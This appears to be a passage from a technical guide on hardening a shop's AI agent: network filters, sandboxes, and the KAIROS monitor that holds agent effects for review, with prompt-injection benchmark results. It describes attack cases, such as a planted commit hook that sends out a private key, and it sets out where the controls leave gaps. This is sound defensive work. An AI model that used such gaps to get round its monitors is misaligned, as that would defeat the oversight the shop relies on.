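The shop may not know about every credential its agent can find. A network filter can block all outgoing connections except those on a short list, an approach called default-deny egress. The shop's agent needs to reach its model, the policy server, the refund service, the database and the mail service. It doesn't need to reach the payment provider, so the shop can leave the provider off the list, and a forgotten copy of the password would then be useless on that machine. In guardscope's tests, such a filter blocked both direct network connections.

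The filter needs some maintenance, because every new supplier or software update may require another entry on the list. It allows or blocks a connection based on its destination, so an agent can still misuse a service on the list. If the mail service is allowed, a script with the mail password could send out the customer list. A helper program on the same machine could also pass on a request if the filter doesn't apply to that program.

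A sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, closes more paths. If `run_shell` runs inside a sandbox without the shop's scripts or passwords, the command `python settle_complaints.py` fails because the file isn't there. But staff added the shell tool so that the agent could run maintenance scripts. Each script they copy into the sandbox lets the agent do whatever that script can do, so they have to review each one.

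### Holding effects at the boundary

A sandbox limits where an agent's actions can have effects, but someone still has to decide which effects to allow. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both without changes to the agent. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and holds doubtful effects at the machine's boundary until a reviewer decides whether to allow them. Tool calls and scripts cross the boundary as the same kinds of file operations and network requests, so the system's monitor checks both.

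For each effect, the monitor checks whether a rule forbids it, whether the values that direct it (such as a recipient's address) come from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. It refuses any effect that a rule forbids, releases any other effect that passes the remaining two checks, and defers the rest to an oracle, which can be a person or a separate language model without tools. The oracle can't release an effect that a rule forbids.

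The agent usually keeps working while the oracle decides. The monitor writes file changes to a temporary layer that only the agent can read. It holds back requests that would change something elsewhere and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, for instance to read a web page, it has to wait.

Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an outside guide to setting up a code repository. One step in the guide is to install a script that runs on every commit. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so the monitor defers the installation. When the agent then commits a change, the script tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy refuses that request, and the oracle now has good reason to discard the script as well. A monitor that had to decide at once would have had to judge the script before it ran.

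The designers guarantee that no effect leaves the virtual machine without passing the monitor, and that none becomes irreversible before its release. The guarantee holds even if the agent is hostile, as long as the monitored channels are the only ways out and the host machine and the monitor work correctly. The designers also trust the company that supplies the model, because the monitor records traffic to that company but doesn't hold it back.

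They measured the quality of the decisions separately on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. The agent ran on GPT-4.1. Progent, one of the systems they compared, limits tool calls with rules that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
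|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

When the researchers turned off the oracle and refused every deferred effect, the agent completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks, while the attack rate barely changed. So the policy stopped most attacks, and the oracle allowed legitimate work that the policy alone would have blocked. Kairos scores well ahead on the researchers' main measure, which multiplies the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed. A bank might still prefer CaMeL, because one successful attack can cost it more than many unfinished tasks.

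Results were weaker in harder tests. On AutoDojo, where a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. Held effects pile up in long tasks, and later steps may depend on them.

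The benchmarks behind these figures didn't test the boundary itself. They simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers used an adapter to pass each tool call's name and arguments to the monitor. In real use, the monitor receives file operations and network requests, which are harder to interpret. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. The delay is small, at about 1.9 ms per file operation and 1.2 ms per request, but calls to the oracle increased token use (tokens are the units of text that model suppliers charge for) by 17.7% on ordinary tasks.

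Kairos would be most useful to the shop for emails, because nobody can take them back. A person could approve doubtful messages before they are sent. The refund limit still belongs in the refund service, because checking it needs only one line of arithmetic and no judgement.

### Closing the shop's gaps in order

The shop's developer could apply these methods from the cheapest to the most disruptive:

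| Step | What changes in the shop | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory and static search | The developer learns about `update_customer`, `close_complaint` and `run_shell` | Everything, until somebody fixes it |
| 2. Registry and a test refusal at start-up | Every tool has a wrapper, and the refund control works | Payments inside `close_complaint`, scripts, and tools without a matching rule |
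| 3. Refund service and narrower database account | No route from the agent can refund more than $500 on an order or change a customer's credit directly | Undeserved refunds below the limit, and credentials nobody has found |
| 4. Sandbox and network filter | Commands can't run the old scripts or contact the payment provider | Misuse of the services on the list, such as email |
| 5. Nightly comparison | Staff learn of any refund without an approval | Losses before the query runs, and harm that leaves no record |

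The third step protects refunds the most. It would have stopped the $900 payment for the television in `settle_complaints.py`, even if the developer had never heard of the script. A shop that can make only one of these changes should probably make this one, and keep the check on `issue_refund` so that the model receives a clear reason when a refund is too large.

Email needs separate treatment because the shop wants its agent to write to customers, and the same route can also carry harmful messages. A control can look for card numbers, and the shop's mail service could accept only the address on the customer's order. Neither check would stop the model from including one customer's medical complaint in a reply to another, since the address is valid and the text contains no card number. To catch this, a person or another model would have to read the message before it is sent.
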